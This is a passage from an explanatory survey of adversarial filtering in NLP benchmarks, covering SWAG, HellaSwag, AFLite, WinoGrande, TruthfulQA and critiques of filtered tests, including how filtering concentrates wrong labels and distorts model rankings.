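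They also argue that some of these correlations are worth learning. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and someone who asks who the US president is without giving a date usually means the current one. Such defaults are sometimes wrong, but a reader without them would struggle with most ordinary text because writers leave so much unsaid.

This second argument is mainly about training data, since removing a cue from a test takes no knowledge away from a model that never trained on that test. But the argument does matter for tests of world knowledge. A test with as many stories about giant zebras as about ordinary ones would measure whether a model follows the story, not whether it knows that elephants are taller than zebras. Gardner and colleagues' rule therefore works well for tests of reading but poorly for tests of what a model knows. Schwartz and Stanovsky's point about pairs of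 words applies to any test, and the n-gram results on BLiMP suggest that the problem occurs in practice.

Balancing the words in a test doesn't make editing unnecessary either. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) cites a toy example by Eisenstein, which shows that a model can change its answer when someone alters an irrelevant detail, even if no single feature of its training data predicts the answer. The example also shows that a model can ignore irrelevant details perfectly when some features of the data do predict the answer.

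## How does adversarial filtering work?

Adversarial filtering uses a model, called the adversary, to find easy test items, so test makers don't have to know which words to balance. They train the adversary on part of the data and check which of the other items it gets right. Then they either replace the easy distractors in those items with harder ones or delete the items.

### Swapping distractors

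*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the swapping method to build a set of 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. One item begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and the model must choose among four endings. The right ending, "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", comes from the video's next caption. One of the wrong endings is "sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll".

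If crowd workers had written the distractors, they would probably have left clues like those in SNLI. The researchers instead had a small language model, trained on books and then on video captions, write 1,023 endings for each context. They searched this pool for good distractors in six steps:

1. Give each context nine endings from its pool.
2. Split the contexts at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
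3. Train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. In the test part, find the easy distractors, which are those that the classifier scores below the real ending.
5. Replace two of them with endings from the pool that score higher than the ones they replace.
6. Repeat with a new random split until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

Suppose the classifier gives the real ending a score of 0.7 and three of the distractors 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The distractors at 0.2 and 0.4 are easy to reject, and an ending from the pool that scores 0.9 could replace either of them. The one at 0.8 stays because it already scores higher than the real ending.

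The adversary combined four small networks that used only stylistic features, such as an ending's length, word choice and predictability. Style should not reveal what happens next in a video, so any success the adversary had must have come from an artifact. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then saw each real ending alongside five of the surviving distractors and picked the best two endings. The real ending was one of the two 73.7% of the time, and it became the right answer to a question only in those cases.

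The filter worked well against the kind of cue it targeted. A simple classifier based on short word sequences had scored 67% on SNLI without seeing the premise, but it scored only 29% on SWAG, where random guessing would score 25%. The best model that Zellers and colleagues tested scored 59.2%. Five crowd workers, voting on a sample of 100 questions, scored 88%.

That gap closed within the year. According to *BERT* (2018), the larger version of BERT scored 86.3%, slightly better than a single expert's 85%.

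### Why SWAG fell, and how HellaSwag replaced it

To find the reason, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, trained and tested BERT on altered versions of SWAG. Removing the context lowered its accuracy only from 86.7% to 74.8%, and shuffling the words of each ending lowered it by less than ten points. Even with no context and shuffled endings, BERT scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best model in the original SWAG study had scored on the unaltered data. BERT could apparently solve most of SWAG by recognizing machine-written text. But the context still raised its accuracy by about 12 points, so these results don't show that BERT ignored the context when it had one.

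Zellers and colleagues ran the filter again with BERT as the adversary to test whether the original adversary had been too weak or the pool of endings too poor. When the endings came from SWAG's own language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, however long the filter ran. When they came from GPT, a much better language model from OpenAI, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. The filter can only choose from the endings in its pool, and SWAG's pool contained too few that could pass for human writing.

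For HellaSwag, GPT wrote the wrong endings and BERT filtered them. The contexts came from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. One wrong ending is advice to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds.

The filter worked less well on longer endings, because longer text gives the generator more chances to make a mistake that gives it away. On WikiHow, the filter reduced BERT's accuracy to about 35% with endings of one sentence, 40% with two and 50% with three. The researchers chose two-sentence endings, on which BERT scored 41.1% and people 93.5%. They call this a "Goldilocks zone", in which the endings are nonsense to people but the best models can't distinguish them from real ones.

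The video captions were shorter and needed more work. After filtering, BERT scored 25.5% on them, but people scored only 60% because many of the machine-generated endings were reasonable. Over several rounds, crowd workers flagged realistic distractors and the researchers replaced them. The researchers also kept only the 25,000 contexts with the highest agreement among workers, which raised the human score to 94%.

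The finished HellaSwag dataset has 70,000 questions. People scored 95.6%, while BERT scored 47.3% even after training on its training questions. Models that played no part in the filtering also did badly. The best model from the original SWAG study, for example, scored 33.3%.

Zellers and colleagues estimated that, without better algorithms, a model would need more than 100,000 years of training on a single graphics card to match people on HellaSwag. Progress was much faster. On the public leaderboard run by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), RoBERTa reached 85.2% two months after the first results, and GPT-4 reached 95.3% in March 2023. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) gives a score of 95.5% on the validation questions.

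HellaSwag can no longer tell strong models apart, but it still separates small ones. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026), five models of about 1.7 billion parameters scored between 51% and 58%. The developers of open models such as Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 still report it, as Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*

The plan in 2019 was to build a new dataset the same way whenever a model solved the old one, using the best generator and adversary available. This works only while generators make mistakes that people notice but models miss. Current language models write far more sensible endings than GPT did, so a test maker today would have much more trouble collecting endings that are actually wrong.

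### Deleting easy items: AFLite

Swapping distractors also requires a generator, leaves a contrast between human and machine text, and retrains the adversary in every round, which takes a lot of computation if the adversary is a model like BERT. AFLite avoids all three problems by deleting items from an existing dataset. *WinoGrande* introduced it, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) developed the theory and tested the method more widely.

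The goal is to find the part of a dataset that simple classifiers are worst at predicting. Let $D$ be the full dataset, $S$ a subset of it, and $T$ a group of items held out from $S$ at random. AFLite looks for

$$\underset{S\subseteq D,\ |S|\ge n}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ R(S),\qquad R(S)=\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\text{accuracy on } T \text{ after training on } S\setminus T\big]$$

$R(S)$ is the expected accuracy of classifiers on items they did not train on. Without the minimum size $n$, the hardest subset might be a handful of strange items.

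Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a real dataset. With only 40 items and an $n$ of 20, there are about 619 billion subsets to compare, and SNLI has 550,000 items. Computing $R$ for even one subset would mean training a classifier for every possible choice of $T$.

Le Bras and colleagues get around this by splitting $R$ into a contribution from each item. The predictability score of item $i$ is the share of classifiers that get it right, among those that did not train on it:

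$$p(i)=\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\mathbb{1}[\text{item } i \text{ is predicted correctly}]\;\big|\;i\in T\big],\qquad R(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}p(i)$$

The second equation holds if every held-out group has the same size and is equally likely. Each item then has the same chance of being held out, so averaging over groups gives the same result as averaging over items. Items with high scores push $R$ up, which makes them the obvious ones to delete. Deleting them also changes what later classifiers can learn, so the remaining scores go out of date. AFLite therefore deletes a batch at a time and scores everything again:

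1. Train a neural model such as RoBERTa on a small share of the data, and discard that share.
2. Use this model to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers, called an embedding. This happens only once.
3. Split the items at random, train a linear classifier (which just weighs and adds up the numbers) on one part, and record its predictions on the other. Do this many times.
4. Score each item by the share of its recorded predictions that were right.
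5. Delete the $k$ items with the highest scores, but spare any that score below a threshold $\tau$.
6. Return to step 3, unless the last round deleted fewer than $k$ items or only $n$ are left.

For WinoGrande, each round used 64 classifiers, each trained on 10,000 items, and deleted up to 500 items with predictability scores of at least 0.75. The remaining items are at best a good approximation of the hardest subset, because deleting the most predictable items in each round doesn't guarantee finding it.

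### One round with six items

The inference items below are slightly shortened from SNLI, but the predictions are invented. Suppose that AFLite trains eight classifiers, each on three of the items, and that each item is held out four times. Let $k$ be 2 and $\tau$ be 0.75.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Right when held out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog is catching a treat | The cat is not catching a treat | Contradiction | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
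| A man in a green apron smiles | A man smiles | Entailment | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Three men are watching tennis | Three men are watching because their brother is playing | Neutral | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| People are throwing tomatoes at each other | The people are having a food fight | Entailment | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| People are waiting in line by a food vendor | People wait at a nice sit-down restaurant | Contradiction | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
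| An older gentleman is speaking at a podium | A man is giving a speech | Neutral | 0 of 4 | 0.00 |

AFLite deletes the cat and smiling-man items. The tennis item also reaches the threshold, but AFLite can delete only two items in this round. The average score falls from 14/24 (58%) for all six items to 6/16 (37.5%) for the remaining four.

New classifiers then score the four remaining items. If only the tennis item reaches 0.75 again, AFLite deletes it and stops, because one is fewer than $k$. If no item reaches 0.75, AFLite stops without deleting anything. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered the real SNLI, AFLite deleted the items about the cat, the smiling man and the tennis match, and kept the other three.

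### Does it remove a cue that someone planted?

In real data nobody knows exactly which items contain a cue, so Le Bras and colleagues also made artificial data. They arranged points of two classes in concentric circles, which no straight line can separate. They gave 75% of the points extra numbers that correlated with the class, and gave the rest random numbers.

With the hint, a linear classifier scored 83.5% on the version with the most widely spaced circles. After filtering, it scored 50.7%, about the same as guessing. A classifier that can draw curved boundaries fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. AFLite had removed most of the hints and left the circles intact. The curved-boundary classifier fell further, from 83.8% to 70.7%, on the version with the most closely spaced circles.

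This is convincing for cues that a linear classifier can use, which are the only kind the researchers planted. The experiment can't show what AFLite does with a cue that is missing from the embeddings or too complicated for a linear classifier.

### What happens to SNLI

On real data the drop was large. Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI down to 92,000 training items, filtered its test items in the same way, and trained several models on the result:

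| | All 550,000 items | Random 92,000 | Filtered 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The random subset shows that having less training data explains only about four of the 30 points RoBERTa lost. RoBERTa scored low partly because the filter used RoBERTa's own embeddings, but BERT scored even lower. People lost ten points, so the filtered items are somewhat harder for everyone, but people went from trailing RoBERTa by 4.5 points to leading it by 15.

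Filtering in repeated rounds lowered RoBERTa's score more than deleting as many items in a single pass with one model, which left the score at 72.1%. The choice of adversary also mattered, since RoBERTa scored 78.9% on data filtered with the embeddings of an older, weaker model. Filtering lowered scores on other datasets too. RoBERTa fell from 90.3% to 66.2% on MultiNLI, and the best image classifier fell from 84.4% to 63.5% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos.

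### Do models learn more from the filtered data?

If AFLite mostly deletes items with artifacts, a model trained on the remaining items should do better on tests that don't share those artifacts. Le Bras and colleagues checked this with a milder filter that kept 182,000 SNLI items. They trained RoBERTa separately on these items, on a random subset of the same size, and on the full data. They then tested each model on other inference sets, including the HANS items on which word-overlap heuristics fail, and averaged the results over five training runs.

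| Test | All 550,000 items | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, subsequence | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, constituent | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| Stress tests, competence | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
| World knowledge | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |

RoBERTa did better on HANS when trained on a third of the data than when trained on all of it. The gains are largest on the subsequence and constituent items, but RoBERTa still got more than half of each wrong, and its constituent score varied a lot from run to run. The study reports only the HANS items whose right answer is "not entailment". A model that had only started answering "entailment" less often would also improve on those items. Scores on the other half of HANS would have shown whether this happened.

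Scores on the other tests changed much less. Training on the filtered data gave higher scores than training on the full data on seven of ten measures, but several of these gains were only about a point. With the filtered data, RoBERTa did slightly worse on sentences with distracting or misspelt text, and lost almost three points on items about who did what to whom. Training on the random subset gave the best score on world knowledge.

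Training an image classifier on filtered data worked better than training it on a random subset of the same size, but much worse than training it on the full dataset. On a set of unusually difficult photos, the classifier scored 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet, 10.4% after training on the 40% kept by the filter, and 8.5% after training on a random 40%.

### WinoGrande

*WinoGrande* was designed to provide many more Winograd schemas than experts could write. Crowd workers wrote 77,000 sentences in pairs, each pair built around a word from a random WikiHow article to encourage variety. Other workers checked the sentences and accepted 53,000. The researchers used 6,000 of these to train RoBERTa for the embeddings, and AFLite cut the remaining 47,000 to 12,282. The full release has 43,972 items because it includes many of the deleted ones as extra training data.

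The deleted items contain a cue that would be hard to find by counting words, because no single word predicts the answer. In one, a monkey enjoys some balls and ignores some blocks, and the reason given is that "he found them exciting". A model can match the positive word "exciting" to the toys the monkey enjoys, and the negative word "dull" in the twin sentence to the toys it ignores. AFLite kept an item that describes neither man positively or negatively, in which Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, "so he had less time to get ready for school".

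The researchers measured the difference between the embedding distributions for the two possible answers. It fell from 2.53 to 0.12 after AFLite, but only to 2.42 after a filter based on individual words. A large drop was likely because AFLite works on the same embeddings. In an independent check, RoBERTa scored 50.0%, exactly chance, when it saw only the words around the blank.

AFLite scores each sentence separately, so it often deleted one twin and kept the other. About a third of the items left after filtering have no twin, so the paired format no longer protects them against simple preferences.

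People scored 94.0% on the filtered test. RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on about 41,000 items, including those the filter had deleted, but did no better than chance when trained on only the 9,248 items that passed the filter. Jev, the model that scored 95.5% on HellaSwag, scored 91.4% on WinoGrande's development items, where people score 94.1%. The five small models that scored 51% to 58% on HellaSwag scored between 55% and 59% on WinoGrande, where guessing gets 50%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so these results are little evidence of which small model is better.

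### A filtered test of moral judgment

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) used a similar filter in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* for ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 everyday scenarios that test whether a model can predict common moral judgments. Some items pair a request, such as "Could you walk my dog now?", with an excuse for refusing, and the model judges whether the excuse is reasonable. It is reasonable to refuse because the dog had a walk 30 minutes ago, but not because the neighbors don't walk their dog.

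They filtered the examples only once. To find the hard ones, they trained two small models on 80% of the examples, measured the models' errors on the other 20%, and repeated this five times with different splits. The examples with the largest average errors became the Hard Test. Where a task scores several related examples as a group, they kept or dropped the whole group. RoBERTa averaged 68.0% on the ordinary test and 44.1% on the Hard Test. ALBERT, the best model, averaged 71.0% and 47.9%.

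The gap between the two tests overstates the effect of filtering. Hendrycks and colleagues drew the ordinary test from the examples left after they removed the hardest ones, so it is easier than the unfiltered data.

On two of the five tasks, the smaller version of BERT scored 44.9% and 48.7% on the Hard Test, below the 50% expected from guessing. It had scored 73.4% and 86.5% on the ordinary versions. This is probably because the models were trained on unfiltered examples, in which the cues usually work, and then tested on examples that similar models had gotten wrong. Many of the cues that helped in training would have pointed to the wrong answer in the test. In the SNLI experiment, by contrast, both the training and test items had been filtered.

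## Does adversarial filtering make a test more valid, or only harder?

Adversarial filtering makes a test harder for the adversary, but it makes the test more valid only if the deleted items could be solved without the ability being tested. The filter deletes items that the adversary gets right, regardless of how it got them right. The adversary may have relied on a telltale word, or it may have used the ability being tested, in which case the test has lost a fair item. Some of the items that the adversary gets wrong are difficult, and others have the wrong answer in the key.

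### How filtering concentrates wrong labels

Suppose a test has 1,000 two-choice items, 50 of them mislabelled, and a model finds the true answer 90% of the time. The model will disagree with the answer key on 95 of the 950 correctly labelled items and 45 of the 50 mislabelled ones. If the test maker keeps only those 140 items, 32% of the test will be mislabelled, up from 5%.

In general, if a share $e$ of the labels is wrong and the adversary finds the true answer with probability $a$, the share of wrong labels after filtering is

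$$\frac{ea}{ea+(1-e)(1-a)}$$

The problem gets worse as the adversary gets better:

| Adversary finds the true answer | Sound items kept | Mislabelled items kept | Share mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 70% | 285 | 35 | 11% |
| 90% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 98% | 19 | 49 | 72% |

Scores on the 140 items would be misleading too. A perfect model would score 68%, because the key is wrong on 45 of them. The adversary would score zero, while a model less accurate than the adversary, right only 80% of the time but with unrelated errors, would score 61%.

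Real filters are less drastic. AFLite, for example, deletes only the items that simple classifiers predict most reliably, and people often check what remains. The same effects could still appear in a weaker form.

### Eighteen adversaries, eighteen tests

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, looked for these effects in four datasets: SNLI, MultiNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They filtered each dataset's validation items with a version of AFLite, using each of 18 models in turn as the adversary. After training all 18 models on the unfiltered training data, they tested each one on every filtered set.

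Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

The ranking of the models also depended on the adversary. On SNLI and MultiNLI, strong adversaries scrambled the ranking. On the two common-sense tests, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied. When the adversary and the tested model started from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places and never rose.

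Phang and colleagues point out that some of this instability is expected. If the remaining items are so hard that every model is close to guessing, chance will decide much of the order. With 1,000 items left, for example, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, while 18 models spread over ten points have an average gap of only about 0.6 points between adjacent ranks. But chance can't explain why models consistently dropped in the ranking when the filter was based on their own pretrained model. That pattern is much better evidence than the instability that the filter was unfair to particular models.

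Filtering also left items whose labels were less certain. Five crowd workers had labelled each SNLI and MultiNLI validation item. They agreed strongly on the items that AFLite deleted in its first round, and less on the ones it kept. Agreement on the remaining items was lower when the adversary was stronger. This fits the arithmetic above, but it doesn't prove that the labels were wrong, because people also disagree about items that are ambiguous or difficult.

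In a related method, people write new items while a model tries to answer them, and keep the ones that fool it. Phang and colleagues tested models on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), an inference dataset made this way. RoBERTa scored well below chance on the two rounds written to fool it, while most other models scored near chance. The researchers' conclusions are tentative because few such datasets exist. They advise test makers to evaluate many models and not to judge a test's difficulty by the score of the model it was written to fool.

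### Is a harder test what we need?

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue against adversarial filtering in general. They argue that finding items on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test, though they agree that ordinary tests contain artifacts and that the best models had little room left to improve on those tests. Bowman also worked on the experiments with 18 adversaries.

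Their main objection is that a test should cover all the skills a task requires, and filtering can remove some of them. If the adversary handles negation well, the filter will delete most of the items about negation, and a later model that handles negation badly will hardly be penalized. They also worry about incentives, because a developer could top the leaderboard with a model that makes different errors from the adversary but just as many. The 80% model in the example above would top the leaderboard this way.

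In a later talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman adds that absolute scores on such tests mean nothing. Anyone who makes mistakes would score 0% on a test made only of the questions they get wrong. Researchers who quote a low score on a filtered test as a measure of a model's ability will therefore understate that ability. Bowman still considers adversarial items useful as training data and for studying a model's weaknesses.

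People who build adversarial tests reply that a fixed test soon stops being informative. Zellers and colleagues argued in 2019 that benchmarks "cannot be static" if they are to stay reliable, because BERT had nearly matched people on SWAG within months. Meta AI (2020), whose researchers helped build ANLI, also called for tests that evolve with the best current models. It argued that a model that is harder to fool understands language better.

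A test on which every model scores 98% is a poor way to compare models. Bowman and Dahl's alternative to adversarial filtering is to write more items, check them more carefully, and have experts fill gaps in what crowd workers produce, as in the contrast sets. They estimate that ten labels for each of 500,000 items would cost over $1 million. They also say that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about 100 times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%, though the standard formula for comparing two percentages gives only about 12 times as many.

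A model that is hard to fool has not necessarily mastered the task, because the items that fool one model may represent the task badly. Replacing the adversary every year would not fix this. The best evidence for filtering is Le Bras and colleagues' finding that RoBERTa did better on HANS after training on filtered data, which suggests that the filter had removed some artifacts. That result mainly supports filtering training data, because a training set with too many hard items can still teach a model well, while a test set with the same imbalance gives a distorted score.

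### Wrong answers in a very hard exam

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, a prominent recent test built to defeat current models, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected expert-level questions from specialists in many fields and generally accepted only those that leading models got wrong. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam results*, 13,000 questions went on to human review and 3,000 were included in the first public version.

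FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI research agents, asked experts to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that they found published research directly contradicting the answers to 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only questions. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models would fail.

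According to a September 2025 update to the post, the exam's makers then ran their own check and found an error rate of 18%. The rate rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as wrong, so much of the gap between the two audits may come from how they treated disagreement.

Filtering could easily produce error rates like these. Suppose 10% of the submitted questions had wrong answer keys, and the models solved three quarters of the sound questions but never matched a wrong key. Out of 1,000 questions, the filter would keep 225 sound ones and all 100 bad ones, so 31% of the remaining questions would be bad.

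But there is no unfiltered version of the exam to compare with, so we can't tell from the audits how much of the error rate came from the filter. Questions this hard are also difficult to write and check. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each one and did not have to verify the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

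Such errors matter more as models improve. If the answer key were wrong on 18% of questions across the whole exam, a model that knew every correct answer would score about 82%. If another model scored 75%, those errors could account for a large part of its apparent failures.

### HellaSwag without the question

In HellaSwag, the bigger problem is the wrong endings. Chizhov and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to examine all 10,042 validation items. It rated at least one wrong ending as utterly implausible in 85.1% of them. One ending is about improving the color of a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". At least one wrong ending had a grammatical error or typo in 68.6% of the items, while the right ending had one in 24.1%.

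They also tested ten models without the text that the endings are supposed to continue. On average, about 68% of the models' answers stayed the same, but this does not mean that the text was irrelevant to 68% of the items. Qwen 2.5, a model with 32 billion parameters, scored about 84% with the text and 62% without it, and was right both times on 60% of the items. Two unrelated sets of answers with those accuracies would both be right almost as often, on 52% of the items.

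The 62% is worrying in itself, because guessing would give 25%. The following table shows how another model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, scored on four common-sense tests. PIQA is about everyday physical tasks. Global PIQA is a newer, multilingual version, and the table uses only its English part.

| Test | With the question | Without it | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.2% | 64.6% | 25% |
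| PIQA | 86.4% | 77.1% | 50% |
| Global PIQA | 84.6% | 79.7% | 50% |
| WinoGrande | 58.9% | 49.8% | 50% |

WinoGrande passes this check almost by design, because its answers are single words, often just names, that carry little information without the sentence. Passing therefore doesn't show whether the sentences themselves contain cues.

Filtering had made HellaSwag hard for BERT, but any later model that could recognize nonsense could use that ability to rule out the nonsensical endings. Doing so requires some sense of what is plausible, so a high HellaSwag score still carries some information. Chizhov and colleagues consider the score a useful rough signal alongside other tests, but a poor measure of common sense.

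Gemini marked only 1.1% of the items as having the wrong best answer, though it marked 8.0% as having more than one correct answer. HellaSwag's human checks may have kept mislabelled items from accumulating. However, Chizhov and colleagues told Gemini which answer was supposed to be right, which may have biased it toward accepting the key.

### A cue the adversary never saw

*TruthfulQA* tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its makers wrote many of the questions against GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right. The largest models turned out to be the least truthful. The 2021 paper considers two explanations, that larger models might be better at imitating human falsehoods and that the questions might exploit other weaknesses of large models. The second would be the kind of unfairness Phang and colleagues found.

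The multiple-choice version had a different problem. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja examined 256 of its questions and found two tricks that worked without reading the question. One is to eliminate options that mean the same thing, since only one option can be right. For example, the options for what "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about include "smoking weed", "smoking marijuana", "secretly about drug use" and "the loss of innocence in children", so a test-taker can rule out the first two. The other trick is to choose the option least like the rest.

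Always choosing the odd one out gave 73% accuracy, compared with 22.4% for guessing. Turner and Kurzeja estimated that the two tricks together could reach 79.6%, although they later found a labelling mistake that makes this figure slightly too high. They also had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the tricks without seeing the questions, and it scored 66.6%. GPT-4, which could see the questions, scored 60% at its release.

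Filtering with GPT-3 could not have removed this cue. The test's makers intended models to answer in their own words and wrote several versions of each wrong answer to help with grading. They later reused those answers as options. GPT-3 did not choose between these options during filtering, so its failures could not show whether the options gave the answer away.

The makers responded with a version that has only two options per question. *New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that nearly all models scored higher on this version than on the old one, and concludes that the extra options had not been helping them much. This is weak evidence, because guessing gets 50% with two options and much less with five or six. A better argument is that the original scoring method rated each option separately, so a model could not compare them. The tricks are mainly a concern when a model sees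 all the options together, which became common later.

The new version has its own surface cues. *Judging by the Cover* reports that a simple classifier got 68.9% of the answers right without seeing the questions, using six surface features such as length, hedging and the number of negations. True answers open with a negation 25% of the time, compared with 6% for false ones. This difference partly reflects the subject, since the right response to a misconception is often "no".

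Filtering doesn't reveal why an item is easy. The same study partly solves this problem by using an adversary whose only inputs are those six features, so its success can't come from factual knowledge. The researchers repeatedly deleted the pair that most strengthened these cues, then restored any pairs they could without bringing the cues back. *Judging by the Cover* kept 476 of the 790 pairs this way. The classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%, while the ranking of 14 models stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.915.

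This method has two drawbacks: it removes only the cues on its list, and it can delete good items, such as a question whose true answer begins with "No". But it is much less likely than AFLite to delete an item because a model could answer it without relying on surface cues.

### The opposite mistake: letting models check the labels

Adversarial filtering deletes the items a model gets right. A test maker who uses a model to check labels can make the opposite mistake by deleting the items the model gets wrong. In the example of 1,000 items, deleting every item on which the model disagrees with the key would remove 45 of the 50 bad labels but also 95 sound items, and the model would score 100% on the rest.

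Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested whether this happens. They used 348 English pairs from BLiMP, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, each judged by 12. At least half of the judges failed to choose the intended sentence in 19 English pairs and 112 French pairs.

Three language models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, checked every pair in two ways, by choosing the better sentence and by rating each sentence separately from 1 to 5. A rating check flagged a pair if the intended sentence did not get the higher rating.

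When choosing between the English sentences, the models agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of the pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose labels people rejected, while a single person caught 47%. Most labels are right, so a checker that nearly always accepts the label will look accurate while missing most of the wrong labels. When the models rated the sentences separately, they caught more of the wrong labels but also flagged many more correctly labeled pairs.

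Tang and Qu then tested ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They had decided in advance to use Gemini's ratings as the main filter because those ratings had done best at finding bad labels in English. Among the pairs that most people supported, the models scored 18.9 points lower on those Gemini flagged than on those it accepted. Removing all the flagged pairs raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than removing the same number at random.

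In one French pair, the intended sentence uses *copinages* and the other uses the English borrowing *plugs*. The judges chose *copinages* 92% of the time, but only two of the ten tested models preferred the intended sentence. Six of the seven checks (two methods on each of three models, plus a vote among the models) flagged the pair. In another pair, the intended sentence is "James is pleasant to flee from" and the other is "James is apt to flee from". Half the judges rejected the intended sentence, but none of the checks flagged the pair.

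People also tend to flag pairs that are hard for models. Pairs that one judge flagged but the other judges supported were 13.7 points harder than the rest, and pairs that a majority of three judges flagged were 21.7 points harder. Gemini's ratings gave a gap similar to that of the three judges. The choices between two sentences give better evidence of a bias specific to models, because the models flagged about as many pairs there as three judges did, but the gaps were larger, at 27.5 to 30.4 points.

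Tang and Qu fixed their methods before repeating the study on 756 Dutch pairs from BLiMP-NL:

| | English and French | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that Gemini flagged but people supported | 364 | 50 |
| How much harder these were for the ten models | 18.9 points | 13.4 points |
| Gain from removing flagged pairs, beyond random removal | 5.6 points | 1.6 points |
| Combinations of model and check with a gap in this direction | 70 of 70 | 66 of 70 |

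The Dutch results confirm the main finding but are weaker evidence that models are worse checkers than people. Under all seven checks, the gap was larger than for pairs flagged by one person, but only one of the seven differences was clearly more than chance. The models also scored about the same on the Dutch and English pairs whether people or Gemini had filtered them. Filtering with Gemini gave clearly higher scores only in French, where the difference averaged 3.4 points.

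In the English and French data, at most two of the 45 pairs of models swapped places in the rankings, so a test checked by a model may still show which model is better while exaggerating how well they all do.

Tang and Qu suggest that the checkers and the tested models share preferences because they learned from similar text, but their data can't confirm this. They also didn't test larger or closed models. Their advice to have people review the pairs that a model flags, instead of deleting them, is sensible either way.

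### Choosing items on which models disagree

Both mistakes come from choosing items by whether a model agrees with the key. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) instead looked for pairs of sentences on which two models disagreed, then asked people to choose between the two sentences. When the models prefer different sentences, at least one model must differ from the human choice.

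One study compared nine models, from word-pair counts to GPT-2, on pairs of eight-word sentences from Reddit. One hundred English speakers judged which sentence in each pair they would be more likely to encounter. On random pairs, the models mostly scored the same sentence higher and did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices.

Sentence pairs chosen because the models disagreed about them separated the models clearly. In one pair, GPT-2 gave "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" a higher probability than "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". Another model, ELECTRA, gave the sentence about rust the higher probability, and all ten people who saw the pair chose that sentence too. Overall, though, GPT-2 predicted human choices best, and the word-pair model did worst.

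Testing two models on the items where they disagree magnifies the difference between them. Suppose one model is right on 95% of two-choice items and another on 90%, with independent errors. They will disagree on $0.95\times0.10+0.05\times0.90=14\%$ of the items. The better model will be right on 68% of those and the other on 32%, so a five-point difference becomes a 36-point one. Choosing items by disagreement doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't concentrate wrong labels as adversarial filtering does. It may still overrepresent ambiguous items, because models could disagree on them more often, so each item needs several judges.

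Golan and colleagues also created new pairs by changing words in real sentences until two models disagreed. For example, they changed "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" to "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". GPT-2 assigned the new sentence a lower probability than the original, but ELECTRA did not. People usually preferred the original sentences to the altered ones, even when a strong model assigned the altered version at least as high a probability. The method can therefore expose weaknesses in the best models as well as rank them.

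Golan and colleagues' method can't find an error that both models make, and its scores don't measure how often a model is right on ordinary text. They also asked which sentence was more likely, not which was grammatical. To use their method for a grammar test, researchers would have to start with well-matched minimal pairs, select those on which models disagree, and keep a random sample of the rest to measure overall accuracy.

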